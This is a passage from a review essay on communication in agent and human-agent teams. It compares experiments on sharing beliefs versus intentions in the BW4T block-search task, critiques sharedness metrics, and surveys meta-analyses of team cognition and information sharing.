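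An earlier pilot experiment gave a third answer. *Compositionality of Team Mental Models in Relation to Sharedness and Team Performance* (Jonker, van Riemsdijk and colleagues, 2011) compared four teams of three agents, which had to find six coloured blocks in nine rooms and deliver them in the order on a list. One team was silent, and the other three sent world knowledge, intentions or both. When two of the colours appeared twice on the list, world knowledge and intentions were about equally useful. When all six colours were different, neither alone was better than silence, and only the team that sent both was clearly faster. Jonker and colleagues suggest that clashes do less harm when colours repeat, because when two agents fetch a white block at the same time, the second block is still useful if the list contains another white.

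### Beliefs against goals

Wei and colleagues tested teams of 5 or 10 robots in buildings with 12 or 24 rooms, and ran each combination of settings 50 times. Belief messages reported which blocks were in a room, which block the sender was holding, and whether the sender was in a room or at the drop zone. Goal messages named the block the sender wanted to hold or the place it wanted to be. When a message stopped being true, the sender withdrew it.

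The robots followed fixed rules for using this information. When teammates shared beliefs, a robot avoided occupied rooms and rooms a teammate had explored. If a teammate was carrying the block the team needed now, the robot went for the next one on the list. When teammates shared goals, a robot avoided any room or block a teammate had claimed, and went for the next block if a teammate was planning to fetch the current one.

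The table shows the averages for five robots making ordered deliveries in twelve rooms.

| What the robots sent | Completion time | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.26 s | 0 |
| Goals | 22.23 s | 288 |
| Beliefs | 15.13 s | 318 |

Sending beliefs cut the time by 44.5%, and sending goals cut it by 18%. The formula $J = T + cM$ adds a penalty of $c$ seconds to the time $T$ for each of the $M$ messages. Sending beliefs gives the best result if the penalty is less than about 0.04 seconds per message, and silence does if it is more, so sending only goals is never the best option.

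On unordered deliveries, sharing beliefs saved 34%. A smaller saving than in the ordered task makes sense because the robots have less to find out. At least ten of the thirty blocks must have the one colour the team wants, so if they are scattered at random, about seven of the twelve rooms contain one at the start. In the ordered task, robots can also report blocks the team will need later, so that somebody can fetch them without searching.

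Goals were much better at preventing interference. Silent robots choose their first room at random, and with $k$ robots and $n$ rooms, the probability that they all choose different ones is

$$P = \frac{n!}{(n-k)!\,n^k}$$

The chance of avoiding a clash in twelve rooms is 38% for five robots and only 0.4% for ten. Four robots would need about 120 rooms to bring the risk of a clash below 5%. Crowding also helps explain why ten silent robots needed 26.88 seconds for the ordered task in twelve rooms, hardly less than five robots needed. Another reason is that robots carrying a block too early had to wait outside the drop zone.

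In the team of ten, sharing goals removed 91.56% of the interference, and sharing beliefs removed 61.6%. A robot that shares beliefs reports a room as occupied only when it enters, and by then its teammates may already be heading there. Sending both kinds of message eliminated interference.

But the teams that sent both weren't significantly faster than those that sent only beliefs. Wei and colleagues explain that robots sometimes chose rooms farther away to avoid each other. Under the goal rule, the first robot to claim a room gets it, however far away that robot is. Suppose a robot is standing outside B4 when a teammate at the other end of the building claims that room. The nearer robot could be in and out before the teammate arrives, so the two probably wouldn't clash, but the rule still sends it somewhere else.

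Sharing goals also didn't significantly reduce duplicated effort. A goal message gave a block's number but not its colour. If a teammate said it wanted block 17, a robot that had never seen that block couldn't tell whether it would supply the red block on the list, so it might fetch another red one.

### Blocks too heavy for one agent

Sharing goals worked better in an experiment that added heavy blocks to BW4T, which Singh and colleagues later built on. Two agents had to deliver nine blocks from nine rooms. On two of the three maps, one agent had to hold the door while the other carried out a blue block. Agents could ask for this help even in teams that otherwise sent no messages. Over 360 runs, sharing goals saved much more time than sharing beliefs, and sharing both saved little more than sharing goals alone.

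Beliefs also had little effect on the third map, which had no heavy blocks, so the greater value of intentions may not depend on joint actions. The goal messages helped mainly by letting an agent know when its partner was taking care of a block, so that the agent could start on the next one. This would help in any ordered task, with or without heavy blocks.

### Who else could fetch the block

Singh and colleagues compared the two kinds of message in their sequential, reciprocal and team tasks. Teams had two or four agents, split evenly into two sides. In the sequential and reciprocal tasks, each side had its own blocks to deliver, while in the team task any agent could fetch any block.

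With two lists of blocks and three sets of messages (world knowledge, intentions or both), this gave 36 combinations. A further experiment on pairs within teams added 12, and each of the 48 combinations ran 30 times, for 1,440 runs. Every team sent messages, so the experiment can compare kinds of message but can't show how much talking helps.

| Task | Teams of two | Teams of four |
|---|---|---|
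| Sequential | World knowledge better | No significant difference |
| Reciprocal | World knowledge better, by less | Intentions better |
| Team | Intentions better | Intentions better |

Singh and colleagues conclude that intentions matter more as interdependence increases, and that team size also plays a role. A simpler account is that intentions matter when several agents could go for the same block. In a team of two, this can happen only in the team task. In the reciprocal task, the two agents depend on each other at every delivery, but they never compete for a block because each can lift only its own colours. Sharing world knowledge still helped them more than sharing intentions. In teams of four, each agent shares its part of the list with a partner, so two agents could go for the same block in every task.

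This account also suggests that findings and intentions help in different ways. Sharing a finding shortens the search for anyone who needs the block. This has no drawback when only one agent can fetch it, but if three agents are free to do so, all three may set off, and two of them will have made the trip for nothing. Sharing an intention prevents these wasted trips but doesn't help anyone find a block.

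In Singh and colleagues' experiments, agents looked two blocks ahead on the list, and in larger teams several of them often went after the same block when they heard it had been found. Agents that shared only intentions had to find everything themselves, so they spread out and wasted fewer trips. More communication sometimes made teams slower. The number of messages didn't correlate with completion time, and in about two-thirds of the combinations agents sent significantly fewer intentions than facts about the world.

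The additional experiment on teams of four provides the clearest evidence. Teams were significantly faster when agents told everybody their findings and only their partner their intentions than when they did the reverse (p = 0.009). Findings are useful to anyone who might need the block, but intentions are useful mainly to agents who might otherwise go for the same one.

### The same news under different names

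The results of Wei and colleagues don't seem to fit. Their five or ten robots all worked from the same list, so there was plenty of opportunity to clash, and yet beliefs beat goals easily. Part of the explanation is that the experiments classify the same news differently:

- *"I am carrying the red block."* Wei and colleagues count this as a belief, and their robots respond by moving on to the next block. In the heavy-block experiment, a very similar message ("I am delivering the third block on the list, which is red") counted as a goal.
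- *"I have delivered the red block."* This was a goal in the heavy-block experiment and an intention for Singh and colleagues. The robots of Wei and colleagues had no need to send it, because the simulator announced the next colour to everybody.
- *"I want block 17."* This was an intention everywhere it appeared, but Singh and colleagues and Jonker and colleagues had their agents add the colour. Without it, the message was often useless for dividing up the list.

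In the experiment of Wei and colleagues, the robots that shared beliefs therefore knew what their teammates had found and which blocks were already on their way. Those that shared goals knew neither unless they had seen the block themselves. In the heavy-block experiment, agents learned from goal messages which item on the list was taken. In both experiments, the messages that worked better were those that let an agent move on to the next block at the right time, though they were beliefs in the first and goals in the second.

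The 2012 result of Harbers, van Riemsdijk and Jonker also fits. Singh and colleagues compare the composition of those teams to that of their own teams of four, in which partners could easily go for the same block.

### What the receiver does with the message

A more sceptical explanation is that the experiments tested hand-written rules rather than messages. A message is only as useful as the rule that turns it into an action, and the programmers had to write a rule for each kind of message.

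In the goal team of Wei and colleagues, for example, a robot announces that it wants to be in B4 and later withdraws the message. A teammate could infer that somebody has probably searched B4 and leave that room until last. The published rules for goals don't include this inference. Under them, the robots use announcements to keep apart, and the information is lost once the sender withdraws the message.

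Ana and Ben's search for a target in one of ten rooms shows how much this can matter. Suppose they announce each room before they enter it, but use the announcements only to avoid being in the same room at the same time. They would then reach the target at two different steps between 1 and 10. If their orders are otherwise random, the earlier step averages $(10+1)/3 \approx 3.67$.

| What they say and what they do with it | Mean steps to the first find |
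|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.85 |
| Announce the next room, and only avoid entering it together | 3.67 |
| Report visited rooms, and never search them again | 3.25 |
| Announce the next room, and never search it again | 3 |

Announcing an intention saves 0.18 steps under one rule and 0.85 under the other, while reporting which rooms were visited, a finding, saves 0.6. Which kind of message helps more here depends on whether the listener remembers the other's earlier message.

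A better memory wouldn't have let goals fully replace beliefs. As with the open doors in the search for the blue block, a robot that knows a teammate has been in a room still doesn't know what is in it. In ordered tasks, a robot needs to know about blocks that a teammate saw and left behind, and it can learn about them only from a belief message. The gap between 22.23 and 15.13 seconds would therefore probably have shrunk but not closed.

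Singh and colleagues acknowledge that a different look-ahead rule could improve the performance of teams that share more, and that their disagreement with Wei and colleagues may be due to how well agents use what they receive. Their agents also ignored some useful hints. An agent that heard a teammate was going to a heavy block could have set off to help right away, but it waited until the teammate had arrived and asked for help. Every agent that was searching or waiting to deliver then came, although one was enough.

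The comparison with silence was also uneven. Wei and colleagues tried several sets of rules for their silent robots and kept the best, but gave the talking teams just one set for each kind of message. To measure how much each kind of message would help an ideal team, an experimenter would have to try several sets of rules for teams that share beliefs and several for teams that share goals, then compare the best of each.

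However, the rules can't explain everything. Communicating goals has a large effect on interference, which follows directly from what the messages contain, because a robot that knows where others are heading can avoid them earlier than one that knows only where they are. In the experiment on pairs within teams, changing who received which message was enough to change the completion time.

### Plans that agents learn to send

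Learning agents could in principle settle whether findings or intentions are more worth telling, because they work out for themselves how to use a message. Hill, Koh and Jishnuanandh (2025), in *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts*, trained two agents to occupy two goal cells on a grid, one each, within 200 steps. Each agent knew its own position but could see the goals and its teammate only within two cells.

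Agents in one kind of team could send a single bit per step and had to learn what it should mean. In another, each agent used a small neural network to predict its next few steps in compressed form. The agent then condensed this plan into a list of numbers and sent it to its teammate.

| Success rate in % | 10×10 grid | 15×15 grid |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| One bit with a learned meaning | 30.8 | 12.2 |
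| Summary of the sender's plan | 99.9 | 96.5 |

The differences are huge, but they aren't evidence that plans are more useful to share than percepts (what the agents see), because no team had the task of reporting its members' percepts. The plan messages may even have included some of them, since the network computes the plan from the agent's current observation and could easily pass on the position of a goal in view.

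The messages also differed in size. Hill and colleagues tried larger vocabularies for the learned messages, but teams with more than three symbols, or more than one symbol per step, didn't reach a success rate of 1%. This suggests that a ready-made structure makes communication easier to learn, whatever the content. Each agent's planning network could also have helped that agent directly, since the agent acts on its plan as well as sending it. Blocking the plan messages after training would have tested this, but Hill and colleagues blocked messages only for the one-bit team, on a smaller grid. That team's success rate hardly changed, falling from 89.4% to 88.6% when the agents could see everything and from 31.9% to 30.3% when they couldn't.

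The silent team's score of zero also understates what a team can do without messages, because training failed to find a workable convention. For example, a closed loop can pass through all 100 cells of the 10×10 grid. If both agents follow it in the same direction, and each stops at the first goal that the other isn't already standing on, they will both be in place within 99 steps. They don't need messages or memory, because each agent's position determines where it goes next.

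### When one of the partners is a person

People don't need a programmer to tell them what to do with a message, but they need time to read it. In a human version of the heavy-block experiment, twelve people each played three games with artificial teammates. The games differed in how much the player got to know:

| What the player was told | Average time |
|---|---|
| Everything | 4.92 min |
| Only what would change the player's own goals | 4.36 min |
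| Only that somebody had delivered a block | 4.72 min |

The selective messages were significantly better than telling everything, which suggests that the players had too much to read. No other difference was significant, so it isn't clear that any of the additional messages helped compared with the near-silent version. Each player directed an agent that searched on its own, so a player who missed a message could often leave the work to the agent for a while.

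Nawar, Verhagen and colleagues compared findings and intentions more directly in *Sharing human mental model with an AI agent to achieve team effectiveness*. Twenty-four people, six in each condition, each worked with one agent to deliver four blocks in a fixed order from a building with twelve rooms. Both partners could send only the kind of message their condition allowed.

| What the partners sent | Mean time (simulator steps) | Messages per game |
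|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,904 | 0 |
| World knowledge | 1,372 | 9.8 |
| Intentions | 1,185 | 14.0 |
| Both | 1,165 | 21.8 |

All three talking conditions were significantly faster than silence, but they didn't differ significantly from each other. The fastest game, at 862 steps, was one with world knowledge only. With just six people in each group, a lucky first room could make a big difference.

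If sharing intentions did help more than sharing findings, the advantage has two likely causes besides the announcement of plans. The intention messages included which block the sender had just picked up to deliver, which Wei and colleagues would call a belief. Without these messages, people sometimes carried a block to the drop-off point only to find that the agent had already delivered one. The agent was also programmed differently when the partners couldn't share intentions, interrupting its search after every four rooms to check the drop-off point.

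Trust followed a different order from speed. Participants trusted the agent most when it shared its intentions and least when it shared world knowledge, even less than when it was silent. Nawar and colleagues attribute the low trust to the agent talking but leaving out what people needed to make sense of its behaviour. Participants could read about blocks in distant rooms, but not about the one the agent had just taken away.

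In other experiments, telling people more about an agent's intentions changed how they saw it, but not how well the team did. In *Explanation in Human-Agent Teamwork* (Harbers, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2012), 16 people each played two games of BW4T with an agent. The agent reported what it saw and did in both games, and in one it also gave reasons, such as "to search for an orange block". The average times were almost identical, 596 seconds with reasons and 593 without. On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated how well they understood what the agent was doing at 6.1 with reasons and 5.1 without, a significant difference.

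This experiment tests the effect of adding reasons to stated intentions. The agent without reasons already announced "I'm going to Room C1", so its partner could already stay away from that room. The task was ordered, so a person could also usually guess that the agent was looking for the next colour on the list. Harbers and colleagues suggest that the task may have been too simple, and that any time saved may have been spent reading the longer messages. Completion times varied by about 100 seconds from person to person, so the experiment could also have missed an improvement of 10%.

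Participants' impressions were a poor guide to performance. In the games with reasons, people who thought their team was working effectively tended to belong to slower teams (a correlation of −0.55), so only asking people whether the explanations helped would have led to the wrong conclusion.

Le Guillou, Prévot and Berberian (2023), in *Trusting Artificial Agents*, found a similar gap between trust and results. Sixty people played 50 short games of *Overcooked* with an artificial cook, and half of them could see what it intended to do. These players trusted the cook significantly more and thought it contributed more. They also pressed fewer keys, but their scores were no better.

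The cook itself was probably the problem. Teams scored higher when the person did more, and lower when players rated the cook's contribution higher. Le Guillou and colleagues take this as a sign that acting alone was more efficient than coordinating with the cook. Knowing a partner's intentions can help a player coordinate with it, but this doesn't raise the score if the player would do better alone. Greater trust could even do harm in such a team if people then left more of the work to the weaker member.

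In the largest of these studies, information passed in the opposite direction, from the person to the artificial teammate. *Gap the (Theory of) Mind* (Amitai, Mirsky and Amir, 2025) analysed the games of 279 people, who each walked to one of several work stations while an artificial "fetcher" tried to bring them the right tool. The fetcher had to infer which station the person was heading for. Whenever the person moved away from a station, it cut that station's weight to a twentieth, and it committed to a station once that station's probability exceeded 95%.

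Some participants could always see which stations the fetcher still considered possible, others could see this by pressing a button, and the rest couldn't see it at all. The three groups took practically the same number of steps (p = 0.965) and amount of time (p = 0.928), and their satisfaction scores didn't differ significantly. Only the written comments suggested a benefit. People who saw the fetcher's beliefs more often described deliberately trying to steer it. Amitai and colleagues found no sign that the display added to mental effort, so difficulty reading it doesn't explain the lack of improvement.

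The participants already knew where they were going, so the display showed them only whether the fetcher had identified their destination. They could also see this from its movements, because while several stations were equally likely, it waited or moved in a direction that suited all of them. Participants without the display could still walk in a way that made their destination obvious as early as possible, a good strategy that many of them described in their comments. Each participant also tried every layout three times, so anyone whose first route had been unclear could take a clearer one on the next attempt.

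## Whether shared knowledge explains better performance

People who could see what the fetcher believed had more knowledge in common with it than people who couldn't, yet they finished no faster. This result fits poorly with a popular explanation of why messages help, which is that they build a shared mental model. Team members with such a model can predict each other and so coordinate with less talk. Cannon-Bowers and Salas proposed the idea in 1990 to explain how expert teams coordinated well without needing to speak.

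When robots believe everything they hear, messages create shared knowledge almost by definition. But testing whether that knowledge makes the team faster requires a measure of how much knowledge the team shares.

### A score for sharedness

The usual measure for artificial agents comes from Jonker, van Riemsdijk and Vermeulen (2011), in *Shared mental models*. It treats a mental model as something that can answer questions. A set of agents $\mathcal{A}$ shares a model $M$ to the extent $\theta$, with respect to a set of questions $Q$, if each agent $A$ has a model $M_A$ for which

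$$SO(M, M_A, Q) = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad Agr(M, M_A, Q) \ge \theta$$

$SO$ is subject overlap, and a value of 1 means that the agent's model covers everything the questions ask about. $Agr$ is the extent to which it gives the same answers as $M$. Jonker and colleagues then extended the measure to models with several components, such as world knowledge and intentions:

$$U_Q(\mathcal{A}, M) = \begin{cases} \max\{\theta \mid Sh(M, \mathcal{A}, \theta)\} & \text{if } M \text{ has no components} \\ \sum_{m \in M} w_m\, U_Q(\mathcal{A}, m) & \text{if it has} \end{cases}$$

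$Sh(M, \mathcal{A}, \theta)$ means that the agents share $M$ to the extent $\theta$. The weights $w_m$ add up to 1 and represent how much each component matters for the task.

Many answers are lists, such as the rooms that a robot knows somebody has searched. A natural score for such a question is the number of items on every agent's list divided by the number on at least one. Suppose robot 1 knows that A1, A2, B1 and B2 have been searched, and robot 2 knows this of B1, B2 and C1. They have two rooms in common out of five, so they score 2/5 = 0.4. Suppose also that both know robot 1 is heading for C2, but only robot 2 knows that it is heading for A3 itself. They then score 1/2 on intentions. With equal weights, their sharedness is

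$$0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.45$$

If robot 1 now reports that it has searched A1, they have three rooms in common out of five, and the total rises to 0.55.

The score has an odd property, which shows up when the only question is which rooms have been searched:

| What two robots have done | Rooms searched | Sharedness |
|---|---|---|
| Both searched the same four rooms and said nothing | 4 | 1 |
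| Each searched four different rooms and said nothing | 8 | 0 |
| Each searched four different rooms and reported two | 8 | 0.5 |
| Each searched four different rooms and reported all four | 8 | 1 |

The first pair gets a perfect sharedness score even though half its work is wasted, because both members did the same thing. A robot that discovers something new lowers the score until it tells the others. A high score can therefore mean that a team communicates well or that its members have all been doing the same work.

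Choosing the weights is also difficult. Jonker and colleagues argue that they should depend on the circumstances, since a firefighter doesn't need to know the details of injuries an ambulance crew is treating. But no choice of weights fits all the results of their BW4T pilot. As a simplification, suppose a silent team scores 0 on both components and a team that sends one kind of message scores 1 on that component. With weight $w$ on world knowledge, a team that shares only world knowledge gets $w$, one that shares only intentions gets $1-w$, and one that shares both gets 1. Setting $w = 0.5$ fits the task with repeated colours, where both kinds of message were about equally useful. But neither kind helped on its own in the task with six different colours, so $w$ and $1-w$ would both have to be close to zero there, which is impossible because they sum to 1. Multiplying the components would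 fit that result better than adding them, and Jonker and colleagues expect the right way of combining components to depend on the situation. They reported times and message counts for the pilot, but no sharedness scores.

### Faster teams share more

Singh and colleagues had all agents log their beliefs and goals whenever one delivered a correct block, and calculated the team's sharedness at that moment from the overlap between the logs. Teams with higher sharedness generally finished sooner. In the team task, for example, teams that sent only intentions had the highest sharedness at all six deliveries and were the fastest on most of them. Singh and colleagues report that Harbers and colleagues also found that sharedness and performance rose together in their 2012 experiment.

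However, the scores of different teams aren't fully comparable. If a team sent both world knowledge and intentions, Singh and colleagues gave each a weight of 0.5. If it sent only one of these, they asked only about that one and gave it a weight of 1. A team that shared only world knowledge therefore lost no points if its members knew nothing about each other's intentions.

A larger problem is that useful messages could raise both sharedness and speed without one causing the other. If the team needs a red block and a robot reports one in B4, the report saves somebody a search and adds to what everyone knows. If the questions cover all colours, a report of a brown block that nobody needs would add just as much to sharedness but save no time. An experimenter could test this by having robots exchange true but useless facts and seeing whether they get faster. If they don't, the gain comes from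 what the receiver can do with a message, and sharedness is only a by-product.

One result does support the shared-model explanation. Sharedness, unlike the number of messages, correlated with completion time, so teams weren't faster simply because they sent more messages. But one would also expect this result if only some messages were useful.

Researchers can't easily use BW4T to test whether shared knowledge reduces communication. Jonker and colleagues' agents announce every block they see and every block they decide to fetch, however much their teammates already know. Showing that a shared model replaces messages would require agents that can choose to stay quiet.

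### Two robots with one memory

A more direct test gives robots shared knowledge without having them send each other anything. *Toward Genuine Robot Teammates* (Gervits, Thurston and colleagues, 2020) describes such a test in a virtual-reality spacecraft. A person had to mark rocks and radiation zones on a map as a rover reported their coordinates. Meanwhile, some of the 72 fuel tubes in the ship's three wings kept getting damaged. The person had to switch off a damaged tube so that one of two robots could repair it.

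The robots couldn't talk to each other. In one condition they shared a single store of beliefs, so anything one learned was immediately available to the other. In the other condition, each robot had its own store, and the person could pass on news by speaking to them. Gervits and colleagues recruited 36 people and analysed the games of 26, 13 in each condition.

| | Separate knowledge | Shared knowledge | Significant difference? |
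|---|---|---|---|
| Score (duration times map accuracy) | 5.60 | 9.51 | Yes |
| Duration, where longer is better | 516 s | 689 s | Yes |
| Map accuracy | 63% | 81% | Yes |
| Damaged tubes repaired | 35% | 54% | Yes |
| Mean time to repair a tube | 160 s | 138 s | No |
| Workload reported by the person | 4.24 | 4.12 | No |

The effect on the score is large, about 1.3 standard deviations, and the condition accounts for about 30% of the variation between teams (a partial eta squared of 0.303). With only 26 games, the true effect could be much smaller or larger. Gervits and colleagues excluded eight people whose games ended almost as early as possible or who scored zero on the map. Excluding people for poor results can bias the comparison, and the direction of the bias depends on which condition they were in.

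The robots with separate knowledge often ended up in the same wing, or travelled for 30 seconds to a wing the other robot had just finished. The person could have prevented this by telling each robot what the other was doing, but people in both conditions mostly didn't.

Gervits and colleagues argue that their result goes beyond showing that communication helps, because the robots sent each other no messages. But a shared memory has the same effect as robots instantly telling each other everything they learn, without using any resources. It also gave each robot more information, and more current information, than it would have had alone. The experiment therefore supports pooling knowledge, but it can't show that having the *same* knowledge matters in itself. A third condition could have tested this by giving both robots an identical but outdated copy of the shared memory.

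The comparison also lacks a good silent team. If the person or the programmers had given each robot its own part of the ship, the robots would have stayed out of each other's way without sharing anything.

A 2026 study from the same laboratory, by Kowalyshyn and Scheutz, in *Are you with me?*, looked at how shared knowledge breaks down between people. Twenty pairs played four rounds of eight minutes in a video game. A "spotter" had written descriptions of the targets but couldn't see far, and a "photographer" had strong binoculars but no descriptions. From transcripts of the conversations, a language model tracked what each player believed, and counted four kinds of mismatch:

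- *omissions*, where one player's model lacks something the other believes;
- *contradictions*, where one player believes something and the other believes the opposite;
- *false beliefs*, which contradict the known facts of the game;
- *unsupported beliefs*, which nothing confirms or contradicts.

It found 1,447 mismatches, or about 18 per pair in each round. Most were omissions, while false and unsupported beliefs were rare. A pair's average number of mismatches over the first three rounds correlated at 0.56 with its number in the fourth. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz point out that this may only mean some pairs always have more mismatches than others.

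Kowalyshyn and Scheutz compared performance for only two pairs. The pair with fewer mismatches scored 8 out of 19 points, and the other scored 5. They describe this as a strong correlation, but any two data points lie on a straight line. They also count every omission as a mismatch, which makes sense only if both players should know everything. The photographer needs to know what the target looks like, but the spotter may not need to know about every bush the photographer has ruled out.

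### Correlations in human teams

Psychologists have much more data on people. *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork* (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010) combined 65 studies of "team cognition", which includes shared mental models and related ideas. A 2017 paper of the same title by Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues repeated the analysis with nearly twice as many studies. *Information Sharing and Team Performance* (Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch, 2009) combined studies of how much information teams share in discussion. The correlations below are averages, corrected for measurement error.

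| Meta-analysis | Studies | Teams | What it measures | Correlation with performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch | 72 | 4,795 | Information sharing | 0.42 |
| DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus | 65 | 3,738 | Team cognition | 0.38 |
| Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues | 128 | 4,943 | Team cognition | 0.35 |

A correlation of 0.38 means that team cognition accounts for about 14% of the variation in performance. Cohesion and teamwork behaviour, such as planning and coordinating, also account for some of that 14%. Together they explained 11.6% of the variation in performance in the 2010 analysis, and adding team cognition raised this to 18.4%. In the 2017 update, team cognition added 5 percentage points.

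The correlations also depend on how performance is measured. For team cognition in the 2010 analysis, the correlation was 0.44 when people rated the team and 0.31 for objective measures such as the number of targets destroyed. For information sharing, it was 0.51 for ratings and 0.21 for objective measures, though the lower figure comes from only eight correlations. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus suggest that raters may be influenced by signs of shared understanding. The lower figures are therefore the better guide to how shared knowledge might affect an outcome such as completion time.

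These studies also tend to measure a different kind of knowledge than the BW4T experiments do. In a typical study, members rate how closely concepts from the task are related, and a program compares their ratings. The ratings capture lasting knowledge about how the task works and who does what, while the robots' scores capture passing facts such as which rooms are empty. The claim that shared models reduce talk is more plausible for lasting knowledge. To interpret Ana walking past room 7, Ben had to know how she usually works, which he couldn't have learned from a list of empty rooms.

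DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus found that shared models correlated more strongly with performance in moderately interdependent teams (0.38) than in highly interdependent ones (0.28). In *Conditioning team cognition*, Niler, Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues (2021) found that across 107 studies, the correlation between team cognition and performance ranged from 0.22 to 0.42 depending on the type of team. They conclude that team cognition matters most when teams have few other supports, such as a clear chain of command or members with similar backgrounds. Similarly, messages help less when the environment already shows the information they would carry.

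This evidence does not establish that shared knowledge causes better performance. Good teams may develop shared knowledge because they work well together, and DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus describe team cognition and teamwork as influencing each other.

### What everyone already knows

Discussion doesn't always spread the knowledge a team needs. In 1985, Stasser and Titus had groups of students choose among candidates for student president, using a design that became known as a *hidden profile*. Group members receive different information about the options, and nobody favours the best one at first. They can identify it only by combining what each of them alone knows. The groups spent more time on information that everyone already had, and discussion tended to strengthen the members' initial preferences.

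For example, Ana, Ben and Carla might be deciding which wing to search first. All three know the same two clues that point west, and each also knows a different clue that points east. If all clues are equally strong, each of them prefers the west because they know two clues for it and only one for the east. Together, though, they have three clues for the east and two for the west.

Chance alone makes the clues that everyone knows more likely to come up. If each person has a 40% chance of mentioning each clue they know, a clue that all three know has a $1 - 0.6^3$, or 78%, chance of coming up. A clue that only one person knows has a 40% chance, and all three eastern clues come up in 6% of discussions.

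This group's sharedness score depends on the question. When asked where to search, all three answer "west" because nobody has said anything useful yet, so they score 1. When asked for the clues, they have two of the five in common, so they score 0.4.

Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch confirmed that groups favour common information over information that only one member has, with a bias of 0.69 on a scale where 0 means equal time for both. Sharing information that only one member had was more closely related to performance than talking openly in general (0.50 against 0.32). This fits the argument that a message helps by giving its receiver something new. The advantage may not hold everywhere. *A meta-analytic investigation of virtuality and information sharing in teams*, which covers 94 studies, found that open sharing matters more for teams that work remotely.

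Groups also shared more when more of their members could have found the right answer alone (a correlation of 0.52). These groups have the least to gain from sharing and would probably do well without it, so some of the link between sharing and performance may be due to able members who happen to talk more.

### Knowing who knows

A team can avoid much of this talk if its members know different things and remember who knows what. The psychologist Daniel Wegner called this *transactive memory*. The idea is that remembering who is familiar with a topic takes less effort than remembering all the details, as Harbers and colleagues explain in their study of BW4T agents that give reasons.

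Suppose four people have searched five rooms each and now need six particular blocks. If they report the contents of every room to everyone, they send 20 messages, each read by three people, for a total of 60 readings. If they instead ask about each block when they need it, with each question going to all three colleagues and one of them replying to the asker, six blocks take 12 messages and 24 readings. If they also know who has seen which colours, they can send each question to one person, which reduces the total to 12 readings. However, the asker has to wait for each answer, and if a colleague is out of radio range, the others can't ask about the five rooms that person searched.

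Identical knowledge can also cause clashes, as when several of Singh and colleagues' agents set off for the same block. Lim (2022), in *Shared mental models and task decomposition*, argues that which team members need similar models depends on how complex the task is and how well it can be divided. If so, a study across the whole team may find no benefit even though similar models help some members.

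The 2010 and 2017 meta-analyses differ on which kind of knowledge is more closely related to performance. In 2010, the correlation was 0.44 for transactive memory and 0.32 for shared mental models. In 2017, the figures were 0.29 and 0.39. If the older studies kept the same results and weight in the 2017 analysis, the newer ones must have averaged about 0.2 for transactive memory and about 0.45 for shared mental models. Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues suggest that specialised, scattered modern teams depend more on a common understanding. A reversal this large could also mean that the result depends heavily on which teams and measures researchers chose.

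The two ideas overlap, because members who divide their knowledge still all need to know who knows what. The four searchers' sharedness score is 0 for "what is in each room?" and 1 for "who searched each room?"

### Shared mistakes

Agreement also does little to help a team if what its members agree on is false. Psychologists therefore distinguish the similarity of members' models from their accuracy, which is usually measured by comparing them with an expert's model. Lim and Klein (2006), in *Team mental models and team performance*, examined both in 71 real-world teams. In the analysis by DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, performance correlated at 0.30 with similarity and 0.34 with accuracy. These figures are too close to show which matters more, particularly because members whose models are all accurate must also have similar ones.

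Messages can spread errors, and when they prevent duplicate searches, they also remove a check on those errors. Suppose Ana overlooks 10% of the boxes in the rooms she searches. If room 7 contains one box, there is a 10% chance that she misses it and reports the room empty. If Ben believes her and skips the room, the box stays hidden. If he searched it too, with the same error rate but independently, they would both miss the box only 1% of the time.

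In the BW4T pilot, a second search had no such value because the agents perceived every block correctly, told the truth and believed everything they heard. The pilot therefore couldn't measure how much a shared mistake harms a team's performance.

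## Whether more messages mean better performance

Messages can slow a team down even when all of them are true. Sending and reading them takes time and attention that members could have spent searching. A report of a good find can also draw everybody to one spot and leave the rest of the building unsearched. Shorter messages take less attention, but they can still cause this crowding.

Handling messages takes up people's attention but hardly burdens simulated robots, which may be why the number of messages didn't correlate with completion time among the BW4T agents of Singh and colleagues.

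### Telling before anyone asks

One way to save attention is to supply facts before anybody has to ask for them. The *anticipation ratio* measures how far a team does this. One version divides the messages that pass on information by the requests:

$$A = \frac{\text{answers} + \text{volunteered messages}}{\text{requests}}$$

Suppose a team makes 10 requests, answers each once and volunteers 15 more facts. It sends 35 messages, and its ratio of facts to requests is 25/10 = 2.5. If its members foresee half of the questions and supply those answers unasked, the team needs only 30 messages to share the same 25 facts, and the ratio rises to 25/5 = 5.

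Butchibabu and colleagues describe another version of the ratio, which divides all communications by the number of requests. A team that answers every question and volunteers nothing scores 1 on the version above and 2 on theirs, so ratios are comparable only between studies that use the same formula.

A high ratio also doesn't show that the facts were useful. If the team in the example volunteered 200 useless facts as well, its ratio would be 22.5. False reports count too. Sperry (1995), in *Distinguishing the communication and coordination differences between superior and good teams*, recalls that the USS Vincennes, an American warship, shot down an Iranian passenger plane in 1988. An officer had passed on reports from subordinates that the aircraft was descending, although the console in front of him showed that it was climbing. If he volunteered those reports, they would have raised the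 crew's anticipation ratio as much as correct ones.

Entin and Serfaty (1999) expected effective teams to switch from requesting information to volunteering it as the workload rises, because nobody has time left for questions. They trained teams of naval officers to adapt in this way, and the trained teams outperformed untrained ones. According to Butchibabu and colleagues, Entin and Serfaty also found that teams that volunteered more information made fewer errors under a heavy workload.

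But the training covered more than volunteering. Sperry analysed data from a navy experiment by the same research group, in which the training also taught teams to recognise signs of stress and to choose between several ways of coordinating. Any of these could have improved performance. Sperry also found that the best teams reported higher workloads than the merely good ones.

MacMillan, Entin and Serfaty (2004) use the title phrase of *Communication Overhead* to mean the time and mental effort of exchanging information. They compared ways of organising command teams in a simulated military mission. Teams designed to need less coordination talked less and performed better than teams with a more traditional structure. The structure could have caused both differences. If Ana controls everything she needs for her part of the mission, she has less to ask Ben and doesn't have to wait for him.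 Telling the traditional teams to talk less would have left their members just as dependent on each other, with fewer ways to coordinate.

### Thirteen teams of four

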